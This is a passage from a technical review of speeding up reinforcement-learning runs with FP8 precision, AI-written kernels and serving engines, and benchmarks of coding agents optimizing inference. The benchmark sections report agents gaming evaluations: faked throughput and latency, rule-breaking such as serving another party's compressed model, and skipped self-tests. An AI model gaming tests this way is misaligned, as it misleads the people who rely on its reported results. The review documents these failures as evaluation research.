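| Zhang | 30B MoE model, up to 8K tokens, 4 B200 | Rollouts and training | 1.31 | 1.12 |
| Zhang | 8B model, up to 8K tokens, 2 B200 | Rollouts and training | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Zhang | 8B model, up to 2K tokens, 2 B200 | Rollouts and training | 1.01 | 0.95 |

(The first row and Zhang's rows convert published reductions in time into speedups.)

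In Zhang's MoE run, generation took only 26% of the step, partly because the learner had to move data in and out of GPU memory and run its optimizer on the CPU. Faster generation therefore shortened the step by 6%, out of a total reduction of 11%.

The run with short answers became slower because 8-bit training adds a fixed delay to each *micro-batch*, the part of a batch that the learner processes at once. During most of that delay, the GPU waits for the host computer to issue its next operation. 8-bit training saves more time than it adds only when a micro-batch has more than about 4,500 tokens. In the MoE run, it also raised the learner's peak memory use from 60 to 75 GiB, which makes it harder to pack runs onto fewer GPUs.

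All of Zhang's runs used one seed and at most 60 steps, so they can't show whether final quality is the same. They do show that giving an 8-bit learner a matching 8-bit engine leaves most of the mismatch in place, since it was only 16% smaller than with a 16-bit engine. Using 16 bits for both the learner and the engine reduced the mismatch by a factor of 2.5 to 10 compared with 8-bit training. If both use 8 bits, they also need the same kind of rounding. Zhang cites a 688-billion-parameter MoE model that collapsed, despite TIS, when its learner and engine used different 8-bit formats.

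Zhang, who built and tested the system with the help of an AI coding assistant, also ran into seven software failures. In five of them, the job finished and its logs looked normal. In one failure, a rule meant to keep the MoE router in 16 bits also matched the names of other layers, so about half of the dense model's layer weights stayed in 16 bits in the engine. This error affected both 8B runs in the table, but a later test without it still found no clear generation speedup at that size. In another, the engine kept an outdated arrangement of the expert weights after an update. The usual mismatch statistic rose too little to trigger an alarm, but running one layer and comparing its output with a reference exposed the fault immediately.

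### Do FP8 rollouts make long runs collapse?

Xi and colleagues conclude that training a 16-bit learner with FP8 rollouts becomes unstable when outputs are long or tasks are hard. In one of their tests with a 16,000-token limit, accuracy collapsed after 20 steps. But Qiu and colleagues used the same combination on Qwen3-8B-Base with a 20,000-token limit and matched the 16-bit run. In *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also matched the 16-bit run, at least in stability, using the same combination and model with a 16,000-token limit.

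Length alone therefore can't explain the collapse. That explanation also doesn't fit Xi and colleagues' own table well, since Qwen2.5-7B failed to converge with the 8,000-token limit but lost only 5 points with the 16,000-token limit.

The clearest difference between the studies is that both stable 8B runs used the TIS correction, while Xi and colleagues name no correction for the runs that failed. This is probably the main reason for the disagreement, but it may not be the only one, because Qiu and colleagues report lower accuracy in their uncorrected run but no collapse. Qiu and colleagues also used each batch for a single update, which avoids other off-policy effects, and the studies used different training problems. A silent software fault like those Zhang found could also cause a sudden failure. Repeating the failed Jet-RL comparisons and adding only TIS would show how much the correction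 explains.

The warning has more support for MoE models. A small rounding difference can send a token to different experts in the engine and the learner, which changes the computation abruptly. Qiu and colleagues ran a 30-billion-parameter MoE model with FP8 rollouts and TIS twice. One run followed its 16-bit counterpart closely. The other, which used a larger batch and different training software, crashed near step 700. A run with FP8 in both rollouts and training stayed close to the 16-bit result. TIS has worked well for dense 8-billion-parameter models over a few hundred steps, but it is less reliable for MoE models and very long runs.

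Training in FP8 can cause a separate failure. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues switched the learner to FP8 as well, a growing fraction of the answers turned into garbled text after about 100 steps. Rounding errors had distorted the ratio of new to old token probabilities, which GRPO uses to limit updates. For tokens in bad answers, the ratio often appeared to have fallen below the lower limit of 0.8 when it hadn't, so GRPO stopped penalizing those tokens too soon. Reducing the lower limit to 0.6 prevented the breakdown but also reduced the reward. Recalibrating the upper and lower limits against 16-bit probabilities every 20 steps restored 16-bit performance, with up to 1.5 times the training throughput.

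### When precision changes which method wins

Researchers can tolerate slightly lower scores if every method loses about the same amount, but a loss that varies by method can change which one scores highest. Suppose method A scores 60 and method B scores 58 in 16 bits, but FP8 lowers A's score by 4 points and B's by only 1. B then leads 57 to 56, and a researcher who ran only the FP8 experiments would choose the wrong method.

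Some settings do behave differently at different precisions. The update limit of 0.8 works in 16 bits but fails with FP8 training. In *QeRL*, Huang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained adapters (small add-on weights) for models stored in 16 or 4 bits. At a learning rate of 0.00003, the 16-bit runs often collapsed while the 4-bit runs stayed stable. A search for the best learning rate could therefore end at a higher value in 4 bits than in 16.

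*QeRL* attributes part of its advantage to rounding noise, which raises *entropy* (how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible tokens) and so makes the policy explore more. But the effect varies with the type of quantization. In Zhang's runs on grade-school math, entropy fell by 49% with 16-bit training and by only 4% with MXFP8, although both models ended near 94% accuracy. On harder math, entropy fell by 74% with another FP8 method and by 31% with 16-bit training. A test of whether an exploration bonus helps might therefore come out differently in each setup. Comparing two policies after the same number of steps could also mislead, because they may be at different stages of training.

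None of these studies tests whether low precision reverses the ranking of, for example, two reward designs. The evidence that low precision affects results is strongest for learning rates, update limits and anything related to exploration, so those comparisons most need a check at 16-bit precision.

Such checks can quickly cancel the gain. If low precision makes a run $S$ times as fast, a group gains nothing once it repeats a fraction

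$$1 - \frac{1}{S}$$

of its runs in 16 bits. For Jet-RL's 1.16× this is 14%, or about one run in seven. The cluster that completes 24 runs a month in 16 bits could complete 27 in FP8. If it set aside enough time to repeat two of them in 16 bits, it could do 25 different runs. With four repeats it could do only 23, fewer than if it had never used FP8.

Low precision is most useful for screening many variants when only the best few need confirmation. In a 12-run comparison, repeating the two leading runs takes slightly more compute than a 1.16× speedup saves. In a 50-run search, two repeats would use less than a third of the compute saved.

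## What have AI systems already improved in serving and training software?

AI models now do some of this engineering. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote faster GPU code that cut the cost of serving users by 20%. Academic teams report larger gains, but many come from simulators or from comparisons with software not tuned for the task. When agents started from public software that its developers had already tuned for the same hardware and an ordinary workload, the gains ranged from zero to about a quarter. None of these projects reports a gain in RL rollouts.

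### OpenAI's own serving software

OpenAI's account, published on July 29, 2026, covers four parts of the software that runs the company's models. One is the *kernels*, the programs that carry out single operations, such as a matrix multiplication, on the GPU.

| Part of the software | What GPT-5.6 Sol did | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Load balancing | Helped engineers analyze traffic, find imbalances and test routing rules | Much lower cost, no figure |
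| Kernels | Rewrote production kernels on its own | 20% lower serving cost |
| Drafter for speculative decoding | Ran hundreds of experiments on the drafter's design, then launched and supervised its training | Over 15% more token-generation efficiency |
| Engine settings | Helped engineers generate and test settings for each kind of workload | No figure |

The 20% figure covers both the rewritten kernels and other kernel improvements by the same model. The model also intervened during the drafter's training when hardware failed or training became unstable.

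OpenAI's staff had trained the model to write kernels in Triton and Gluon, two GPU programming languages the company maintains. They also built tools for checking the results, including an open-source one called FpSan. OpenAI doesn't say who chose the problems, how much of the model's code the engineers rejected, or how many hours they spent on the work.

OpenAI states no baseline for these figures. For the 20% cost reduction, it doesn't name the earlier version, the hardware or the mix of requests. If cost is proportional to GPU time, a 20% reduction means the same GPUs can serve 1.25 times as many tokens. Multiplying this by the drafter's factor of 1.15 would give 1.44, but faster kernels may also have raised token-generation efficiency, so the two figures could partly count the same gain. There is also no estimate of what OpenAI's engineers would have achieved over the same months without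 the model, and no outside check of the figures.

OpenAI made a similar claim when it announced the previous model, GPT-5.5, reporting more than 20% faster token generation. It isn't clear whether the GPT-5.6 figures start from software that already included this gain, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be multiplied together either.

These claims have one advantage over most academic results because they concern software in production. OpenAI says it checks that each change improves the whole system, not just an isolated benchmark.

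Of these gains, faster kernels should carry over to RL if OpenAI generates rollouts with the same engine. The drafter's speedup is less certain to carry over, because Nvidia's experiments showed that such speedups depend heavily on the drafter's training data, and OpenAI presumably built this one for users' requests. Routing requests between regions would do little for an RL run inside one cluster.

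### The automated search loop

Much of the academic work uses a simple loop in which a language model proposes code and a program tests it. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried three open-source versions of this loop on ten computer-systems problems. Their Berkeley group is separate from the one behind SpecActor.

1. The search program writes a prompt with the problem, the existing code and a few earlier attempts with their scores.
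2. A language model writes a new version of the code.
3. An evaluator runs the new version on a fixed set of workloads, checks the output and measures performance.
4. The search program stores the code with its score.
5. It selects some of the stored versions, usually good ones that differ from each other, as the starting point for the next round.

The loop suits this kind of engineering because results are easy to check. For example, a test can confirm that a load balancer has assigned every task and measure whether it did so faster.

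One of the ten problems was expert load balancing. A mixture-of-experts model spreads its experts over many GPUs, and a GPU with a popular expert can keep all the others waiting. The serving system therefore makes extra copies of popular experts and assigns each copy to a GPU. It has to repeat this when traffic changes, so the calculation should be fast.

The search found an algorithm that ran 13 times as fast as the best implementation the researchers knew of, a proprietary one, and balanced the load equally well. The search took 100 rounds, five hours and at most $15. An earlier paper, *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), had reported a fivefold speedup on the same problem.

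One of the solutions chose how many copies each expert gets using Hamilton's apportionment, a method for dividing seats in a parliament. Suppose three experts receive 50%, 30% and 20% of the tokens and there is room for eight copies. Their exact shares are 4, 2.4 and 1.6 copies. The method rounds these down to 4, 2 and 1, then gives the remaining copy to the third expert, which has the largest remainder. The result is 4, 2 and 2, so no copy handles more than 15% of the tokens. This takes a few operations, whereas the slower approach searches for a good division step by step.

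The 13-fold speedup applies only to the rebalancing calculation. If a serving system spent 2% of its time on rebalancing, the new algorithm would make the whole system about 2% faster.

The loop also automates only part of an engineering project. In a survey of 31 doctoral students, designing and evaluating algorithms took a little over 40% of systems research time. Even if AI did that part instantly, a project would finish at most about 1.7 times as fast, because people would still have to choose the problem, build the evaluator and write up the result. The search doesn't always succeed, either. It found nothing better than the published method for reducing the cost of moving data between cloud providers.

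Most of these searches ran in simulators, partly because a simulator can test a candidate much faster than a real cluster can. *Glia* (Hamadanian, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a search, also run in a simulator, for a request router, the part of a serving system that decides which GPU handles each request. Glia's agents form a hypothesis about the bottleneck and design experiments to test it, instead of mainly editing code and keeping the versions that score well.

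Glia first tried about ten simple routing rules without much success. It then collected more detailed data from the simulator and found that 26% of requests had been interrupted and restarted. These took 48 seconds on average, compared with 37 for the others. The agents suspected that some GPUs were running out of memory while others had room to spare, so they redesigned the router. Requests then took less than half as long on average as under a common rule that sends each one to the GPU with the shortest queue. With a router from OpenEvolve, one of the search programs the Berkeley group used, the mean completion time was 1.6 times as long as with Glia's.

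Glia took two hours to match a human expert who had spent two weeks on the problem. The expert is a better baseline than the common routing rule, because a group that cares about speed would have someone tune the router.

Glia's gain might be smaller in RL, because Glia reduced the mean completion time and a synchronous RL step has to wait for the last rollout. Fewer restarts would still save computation, because inference engines also interrupt RL rollouts when they run out of cache space, as in Nvidia's FP8 tests.

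### Hidden weaknesses

A program that wins on the evaluator's workloads can do badly on others. *AICHILLES* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for such cases automatically. It runs the human-written and AI-evolved programs on the same inputs and searches for valid inputs on which the evolved program crashes, takes much longer, uses much more memory or gives a worse answer.

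The team applied the tool to 30 evolved programs and found 49 distinct weaknesses. Three search systems using two language models had produced the programs for five applications, including expert load balancing.

| Weakness of the evolved program | Cases |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 25 |
| Much more memory | 11 |
| Crash or invalid result | 7 |
| Worse solution | 6 |

The team's main example is Prism, a method for deciding which GPUs in a shared cluster should hold which models. The Berkeley group had also tested its search on Prism and found placements about 21% cheaper than the published solution. The human-written version is a simple 45-line rule that looks at each GPU once and chooses the least loaded. Engram, a search system, replaced it with 456 lines that try many orderings and then repeatedly swap models between GPUs. The new code scored higher on the original workloads, but it became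 much slower as the cluster grew and produced worse placements on some new workloads.

OpenEvolve's version has only 66 lines, but for every GPU it considers, it checks all the others again. On a cluster of 10 GPUs, placing one model therefore takes roughly 100 checks instead of 10, a difference that would barely be noticeable in a small test. On 1,000 GPUs, it takes about a million checks instead of a thousand.

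These counts don't show how often each version performs better on ordinary inputs, because the tool searches only for inputs on which the AI version is worse. A group that runs one known workload may never encounter most of the 49 weaknesses. But outputs can grow much longer during an RL run, as in Nvidia's base-model experiment, so a scheduling rule that an AI evolved on the first steps could fail on later ones.

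Zhou and colleagues also fed the tool's findings back into the search and penalized programs with weaknesses. The final programs avoided those weaknesses, but their advantage over the human version shrank, and some performed about the same as it. Part of the reported improvement had therefore come from giving up robustness. Prompting the model to write robust code wasn't enough to prevent the weaknesses.

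### A serving engine written by agents

Evolutionary searches usually change one small piece of a program. In *VibeServe*, Kamahori, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write entire serving engines, each for one model, one type of hardware and one workload.

One agent writes code. A second compares the output with a slow reference implementation and looks for cheating, such as stored answers to the test prompts. A third measures speed and looks for bottlenecks. A planning agent then uses a list of open issues and notes from earlier rounds to choose the next task. With this division of labor, the system reached about 10,000 tokens a second in 25 hours for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while a single agent doing everything reached 617 in 35 hours. The single agent repeatedly skipped its own accuracy and speed tests.

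The hardest test used Qwen3.5-397B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters, on four AMD MI300A chips. It simulated a chat service on real hardware and counted only responses that met limits on waiting time. The released version of SGLang couldn't run this model on these chips, so agents first had to adapt it.

| Engine | Time budget | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang, adapted and tuned by agents | Shorter | 961 |
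| SGLang, adapted and tuned by agents | 105 hours | 1,637 |
| New engine, written by agents | 105 hours | 2,242 |

The new engine produced 2.33 times as many tokens as the first version of SGLang, but only 1.37 times as many as the second, which came from a longer effort. Most of the apparent advantage over the first version therefore came from the extra time spent on the new engine. At list prices, AI tokens and GPU time cost about $3,289 for the new engine and about $2,725 for the second version of SGLang.

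The 1.37 figure compares two starting points, SGLang and a new engine. Agents produced both results, so it doesn't compare AI with human engineers. For about the first 60 hours, the two efforts progressed at a similar pace, and SGLang was briefly ahead. SGLang then leveled off at around 1,600 tokens a second, while the new engine kept improving.

Kamahori and colleagues attribute the difference to how many parts of the software a change affects. For example, speculative decoding sped up the new engine by 16–20%. The agents working on SGLang tried twice to add it, but the first attempt failed the accuracy tests and the second produced no speedup. The agents working on the new engine controlled all of its code, so they could change several parts at once. Each effort ran only once, and speeds varied by about 10% between servers, but the 37% difference is probably too large to be due to chance.

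The new engine was also faster in a second comparison, in which the team replayed recorded requests from coding agents to a 35-billion-parameter model on older AMD chips. About 25 hours after the first measurement, it reached 1,375 tokens a second, compared with 815 for the agents' version of SGLang. This workload resembles agentic RL more than the chat service does.

On common hardware, AI agents gained almost no throughput by writing a serving engine from scratch. Their engine for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 matched vLLM's throughput and beat SGLang's by 5%, and building it would have cost about $744. A group that trains a popular model on Nvidia GPUs should therefore expect little gain from this approach unless its workload is unusual.

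Using such an engine for RL would require stricter accuracy tests. For the 397-billion-parameter model, the agents' engine had to match the reference model's most likely token in at least 1,074 of 1,088 positions and reproduce five complete answers. That test is reasonable for a chat service, but an engine can pass it while giving the most likely token a probability of 0.50 instead of 0.60, which in RL would add to the training-inference mismatch. The engine would also have to accept new weights throughout the run, which none of the tests measured.

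### Faster training software

AI agents have also sped up training itself, the work that the learner does in RL. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which an agent adjusts a training *recipe* without rewriting the training code. The recipe includes settings such as how the software divides the model among GPUs and which intermediate results it keeps in memory. The agent runs a short test, looks for the bottleneck, changes one setting or a few connected ones, and tests again.

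In the best result for GLM-4.5, a 355-billion-parameter model, the agent raised training throughput from 728 to 1,119 tokens per second per GPU on 128 Nvidia B200s. It first kept most of the communication between experts inside each server, which made no difference. It then stopped dividing individual layers among GPUs, because that also requires a lot of communication, but the model no longer fit in memory. To make it fit, the agent had the GPUs discard intermediate results and recompute them when needed. This added arithmetic, but the GPUs had been waiting for much of the time anyway, and training became 47% faster. Smaller changes produced the rest of the gain.

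That was the best of three attempts. The other two gained only 22% and 25%, because the agent gave up on the new layout when it ran out of memory, despite instructions to retry. The three attempts averaged 969 tokens per second in a final measurement, 34% more than the original recipe. With the same maximum budget, random search averaged a gain of 8% and an earlier AI tuner found no improvement.

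The original recipe was written for H100s, which left room for improvement on B200s. The same approach gained 7–26% where Nvidia had published recipes for the tested hardware. It gained 7% for Llama-3.1-405B and nothing for Mixtral-8x22B.

Amazon also uses the system in production. Across nine jobs with three models, the new recipes achieved on average 1.7 times the throughput per GPU of recipes tuned by the company's own experts. The largest gain was a factor of 3.9, but that recipe used half as many GPUs, so the whole job ran only about twice as fast. Fan and colleagues developed the system on these same three models, so the gains may be smaller on others.

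A faster recipe can change what the model learns without causing an error. For example, one option for mixture-of-experts models discards tokens when an expert is assigned more than it can process. The system rejects settings known to change the training, and any recipe whose first-step loss differs from the original by more than 5%. In tests with deliberate and known faults, these checks caught all 29 wrong settings and all five errors in the model's calculations. They missed all nine faults that affected only the training signal or the weight update, such as GPUs failing to combine part of their gradients. Such faults would be especially harmful in RL research, where researchers could mistake their effects for a property of the method under study.

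### What a faster learner adds

Speeding up the training stage matters more as generation takes up less of the step. In Nvidia's run with the reasoning model, the training stage took 31.4 of the step's 185.3 seconds. If an agent made that stage 1.34 times as fast, the average gain for GLM-4.5, the step would be about 8 seconds shorter.

| Generation | Step before | Step with faster training | Further speedup |
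|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 185.3 s | 177.3 s | 1.04 |
| Measured speculative decoding | 137.4 s | 129.7 s | 1.06 |
| Generation 4 times as fast | 85.1 s | 77.1 s | 1.10 |

(This is simple arithmetic from Nvidia's stage times. It assumes that the gain for a much larger model would carry over to this one.)

Some of the gains may not carry over to RL. The largest improvement on a public recipe, a factor of 2.6 for the model MiniMax-M2, started from an RL recipe that kept the optimizer's data in CPU memory. Moving that data to the GPUs was one of the main improvements. But the tests measured training on ordinary text and left out the copying of weights that rollouts need. In an RL run where the serving engine and the learner share GPUs, the KV cache may need the GPU memory that the optimizer's data would take up. The project didn't test this conflict because rollouts were outside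 its scope.

An average tuning attempt on GLM-4.5 took 669 GPU-hours, more than an entire 480-GPU-hour run in the earlier example. For runs of that size, a group would have to reuse the recipe many times before it saved more GPU time than the tuning used.

### How much depends on the baseline

| Source | What AI improved | Setting | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Kernels | Production | Not stated | 20% lower serving cost |
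| OpenAI | Drafter | Production | Not stated | Over 15% more token-generation efficiency |
| Fan and colleagues | Training recipes at Amazon | Production | Recipes tuned by Amazon's experts | 1.7× throughput per GPU on average |
| Fan and colleagues | Four Nvidia benchmark recipes | Testbed | Nvidia's recipes on the same type of GPU | 1.07–1.26× throughput |
| Kamahori and colleagues | Engine for an 8B model, H100 | Testbed | vLLM | About equal throughput |
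| Kamahori and colleagues | Engine for a 397B model, MI300A | Testbed | SGLang improved by agents for equal time | 1.37× throughput |
| Cheng and colleagues | Expert load balancing | Mostly simulators | Proprietary algorithm | 13× faster rebalancing, same balance |
| Hamadanian and colleagues | Request routing | Simulation | Shortest-queue rule | Mean completion time 2.2 times lower |

The testbed results suggest that the gain depends mostly on how well the starting software fits the task. Agents did best on unusual hardware, with recipes written for other machines, and on parts of the software that no one had spent much time on. Amazon's results are an exception, since its own experts had tuned the original recipes. Those results also suggest that a company's internal software can have more room for improvement than a public benchmark recipe, which many engineers have worked on. The same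 may be true of research groups' own RL code.

The simulated gains are the hardest to convert into faster rollouts because they describe only one component or a delay, not the whole system. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (Shen, Huang and Dong, 2026) similarly notes that test scores only approximate behavior in deployment, where a program that scores well can still cost more or break a requirement. It also finds that researchers have hardly used language models to deal with slow workers that hold up a job or to choose numerical precision. Both are familiar problems in RL.

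## How reliably do AI agents optimize inference in controlled tests?

Benchmarks give every agent the same task and count the failures, which teams that build optimization systems mostly leave out of their reports. In the two benchmarks that had agents deliver a complete server, about a third of the attempts ended without a valid one. The best agents beat standard engine configurations by wide margins, but in the only benchmark that also included an automated search over engine settings, the search scored higher than every agent.

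### Four benchmarks

*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) collects 54 changes that engineers made to speed up vLLM or SGLang. For each one, an agent receives the code from before the change and a description of the bottleneck, and has two hours to write its own patch. The benchmark compares this patch with the engineer's.

*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of engineering. Its 53 tasks come from recent changes to SGLang, such as support for a new model, and hidden tests check whether the agent's patch works. Only three tasks set a speed requirement, so the results mainly show whether agents can change an inference engine without breaking it.

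*InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave each agent one H100, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and no starting code. The agents worked on four scenarios: a fast first token on long prompts, fast decoding of a single long answer, high throughput with up to 64 requests at once, and a balance of all three. The score is the speedup over a plain PyTorch server, and an invalid result counts as 1×.

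*ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a slow but working server to optimize, then tested the result by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents. The score, called dollars per dollar, is the value of the processed tokens at fixed API prices divided by the cost of the GPUs, counting only requests that meet limits on waiting time. For example, $3.65 of tokens from $0.83 of GPU time scores 4.40. The workload resembles agentic RL because each session builds up a long shared context and each request must wait for the previous response.

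| Benchmark | Agents | Time limit | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO-Bench | Four, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5 | 2 hours | The engineer's patch | 39% of attempts fixed the right bottleneck and came within 5% of the engineer's speed or beat it |
| InferenceBench | 15, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | 2 hours | PyTorch, default engines, settings search | 117 of 180 runs valid; best agent 8.08× |
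| SWE-Serve | 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5 hours | Hidden tests | Best two models passed 75%, the weakest 35% |
| ServerBench | 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6 Astra | 8 hours | SGLang and vLLM with standard configurations | 22 of 33 results valid; 13 better than the best engine |

(The 39% is simple arithmetic from the published counts for the four agents.)

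### One task from start to finish

One ISO-Bench task concerned FlashAttention, the code that vLLM uses to compute attention. The CPU normally issues every GPU operation separately, which takes time. vLLM avoids most of this delay by recording a sequence of operations once and replaying it, a technique called CUDA graphs. Part of the attention code is outside the recording, so the CPU has to run it on every pass.

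The agent was TRAE, an open-source framework from ByteDance, running Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was given the old vLLM code and told to reduce the CPU's work in this operation without changing any output. It found that the operation rearranged its three inputs (the queries, keys and values) each time it ran. The agent moved the three lines of code that did this into the function that calls the operation, as the engineer had done. Throughput rose by 21%.

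Nangia and colleagues checked such patches in three ways. They ran the original change's speed test on an H100 and compared the result with the engineer's. They then used a language model to judge whether the patch addressed the same bottleneck. They also tested the served model's accuracy, which stayed within the allowed range for every patch that passed the first two checks.

The agent's patch includes a comment signed "woosuk", and Woosuk Kwon is the first author of the paper that introduced vLLM. The agent may have imitated other signed comments in the code, or it may have remembered the published fix. Nangia and colleagues warn that models have probably seen many of these public changes in training, so the 39% could overstate how well agents handle new problems. When Williams and colleagues allowed web access in a pilot, all three models they tested retrieved material from the published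 solutions, so the main test blocked web access.

### Default settings, settings search and experts

A settings search uses a simple program, without a language model, to launch the engine with some combination of documented settings, such as the batch limit, the precision and the number of drafted tokens. The program measures the speed and then tries another combination. Random search picks each combination without using earlier results, while a method called SMAC uses them to choose the next one. Yeon and colleagues gave each search the same two hours as the agents. The table shows speedups over plain PyTorch.

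| Method | Overall | First token | Single long answer | Throughput | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default settings | 4.05 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 48.69 | 1.96 |
| SGLang, default settings | 3.92 | 1.22 | 1.77 | 51.12 | 2.14 |
| Best agent overall (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 8.08 | 3.47 | 12.03 | 33.93 | 3.01 |
| Random search, vLLM | 10.20 | 4.21 | 11.34 | 41.81 | 5.42 |
| SMAC, vLLM | 11.53 | 4.37 | 15.23 | 46.70 | 5.69 |

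The best agent's 8.08× gain is only 2.0× when measured against vLLM's defaults, and it is 30% below SMAC's. Eight of the 15 agents scored lower overall than vLLM's defaults, partly because some of their runs failed. At the paper's prices, SMAC's two hours on the GPU cost about $4, while an average Sonnet 4.6 run cost about $21 including API fees.

Throughput matters most for RL, because a training step begins with a large batch. Every agent's average throughput was below the defaults of both vLLM and SGLang. Searching those two engines' settings didn't beat the defaults either. SMAC's result for vLLM was slightly below the default, and searches over SGLang's settings reached only 32–33× against a default of 51×. The large gain came from another engine, Hugging Face's TGI, which went from 42× by default to 77–89× after a search. When Yeon and colleagues required GPT-5.4 to use TGI, its throughput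 score rose from 25.84 to 61.38. So the choice of engine mattered more than the tuning, and almost every agent chose vLLM without testing another.

Decoding a single long answer resembles the end of an RL step, when only the longest rollouts are still running. In this scenario, Sonnet 4.6 made inference 5.3 times as fast as vLLM's defaults, usually by using 8-bit weights, sometimes with speculative decoding. The gain on real rollouts may be smaller, because the test made the served model write up to 8,192 tokens even if it would have stopped much earlier. Text produced after the natural end is often repetitive, which would make it unusually easy for speculative decoding to predict.

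In 100 of 216 attempts on ISO-Bench, the agent's patch was faster than the expert engineer's or within 5% of its speed. Of those 100 patches, 85 also addressed the right bottleneck. Success varied greatly by codebase.

| Agent | Successes on vLLM (39 tasks) | Successes on SGLang (15 tasks) | All 54 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | 4 | 41% |
| TRAE, Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 12 | 43% |
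| Codex CLI, GPT-5 | 8 | 12 | 37% |
| TRAE, GPT-5 | 7 | 13 | 37% |

Claude Code was the best agent on vLLM and the worst on SGLang, although all four agents had similar totals. Claude Code and TRAE also got very different results with the same model, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. An agent's rank on one codebase is weak evidence of its rank on another, and 15 tasks is a small sample.

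The 5% margin makes some results hard to interpret. An agent that achieves half of an engineer's 30% speedup counts as a failure. If the engineer gained only 4%, a patch with no effect on speed counts as matching the engineer. The benchmark also excludes changes to more than ten files, which leaves out much of what an expert would do to redesign scheduling or memory management.

On ServerBench, the best agents scored 1.8 to 4.9 times as high as the best engine. SGLang ran with the configuration its developers recommend for each model, which is a fairer baseline than default settings. But Zhong and colleagues did not compare the agents with a settings search or with a system that experts built for the same workload.

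These ratios also don't translate directly into tokens, because a request that slightly misses a waiting limit scores nothing. One server built by Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.99 during development and 0.48 in the final test, a fall of 84%. The published scores and the share of tokens that met the limits imply that the value of all the tokens it processed, on time or late, fell by only about 27%. No user waits for an RL rollout, so the value of all tokens is the better guide for RL. By that measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat Opus 5.5 by 6.42 to 5.56 on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, though its official score was slightly lower.

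### How attempts fail

The counts below come from different tests, and some of the categories overlap, so they don't add up to a single failure rate.

| Failure | Benchmark | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong bottleneck | ISO-Bench | 33 of 216 attempts |
| Right bottleneck, but a broken patch or one more than 5% slower than the engineer's | ISO-Bench | 98 of 216 attempts |
| No working server at the end | InferenceBench | 18 of 180 runs |
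| Breaking the rules to get a better score | InferenceBench | 11 of 180 runs |
| Accuracy below the limit | InferenceBench | 23 of 180 runs |
| Failure only when serving a real model end to end | SWE-Serve | About a third of patches that passed every other test, on 19 tasks |
| Valid vLLM server, but at most one non-default configuration tried | InferenceBench | 105 of 180 runs |

Agents rarely targeted the wrong bottleneck on ISO-Bench, but the task description had already pointed to the problem. On ServerBench the agents had to find it themselves, and some misjudged what would help. Claude Opus 5 tested an n-gram drafter that searches the prompt on random text, saw no benefit and dropped it. Opus 5.5 also saw no benefit at first, but it then examined 60 real replies from the workload, measured 2.1–2.3 tokens per speculation step, and adopted the method.

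In a small follow-up experiment, Zhong and colleagues resumed Opus 5 twice from the same point for two hours and gave only one copy the drafting measurements from its own server's replies. Only that copy adopted speculation, and its server scored 1.13 and 1.31 times as high in two tests. An agent that tunes a drafter for RL should therefore test it on actual rollouts, ideally including late ones.

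On ISO-Bench, agents found the right bottleneck in 85% of attempts, but 98 of the resulting patches, more than half, failed to match the engineer's. In one case, the agent had the same idea as the engineer, replacing slow pattern matching with a simple text search, but its patch didn't run because of elementary Python mistakes such as writing "none" for "None". Other patches among the 98 worked but were slower than the engineer's, and the benchmark doesn't separate these from the broken ones.

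**Tuning to the test.** One agent on InferenceBench submitted a server that appeared to generate a physically impossible 118 million tokens a second. It still passed the accuracy test, by a margin of less than one question. In two other runs, the agent's server sent a blank first token before the model had started processing the prompt, which made the wait for the first token appear close to zero. The instructions affected how often agents broke the rules. When Yeon and colleagues removed the list of suggested optimizations, 6 of 12 runs with Claude Opus 4.7 broke them, often by serving a compressed model that someone else had prepared.

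An agent can also fit its server to an unrepresentative sample without cheating. The Opus 5.5 server whose score fell from 2.99 to 0.48 was last tested during development on an unusually light workload. Only about 4% of 128 other workloads scanned started with fewer requests ready to run. The final workload was close to the middle of the range. ServerBench allows one rerun after a clearly anomalous failure and reports the better result. Its reported score for Opus 5.5 on this task is 2.64, which must come from another attempt.

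In another ISO-Bench task, an agent matched the engineer's speedup on the Bamba-9B model, but the model's accuracy fell from 32% to 0%. The agent's patch had replaced a flexible dimension in a calculation with a fixed number, so the engine computed the wrong values.

Smaller tests can miss such errors. On the 19 SWE-Serve tasks with end-to-end tests, 69% of patches passed all the other tests, but only 46% passed everything. Only part of this gap arises because any shorter test suite lets more patches through. In a control on 12 tasks, removing the end-to-end tests turned twice as many failures into passes as removing the same number of other tests. Patches also failed more often on GPU tasks that tested stored state (by 21 percentage points) or simultaneous requests (by 29 points), both of which RL rollouts involve.

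On ServerBench, Kimi K3's server crashed when it stored the same prompt prefix in its cache a second time, although an isolated test with a new engine had passed. This failure would have been especially serious in RL. GRPO sends the same prompt several times in every group, so the server might not have completed a single step. In 8 of the 11 unsuccessful entries, a symptom related to the failure had appeared before submission.

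Opus 5.5 looked for these errors by shrinking its server's cache to force requests to stop and resume. It found that some outputs came from memory that the program had never filled. After the repair, the server passed the same stress test in all three attempts.

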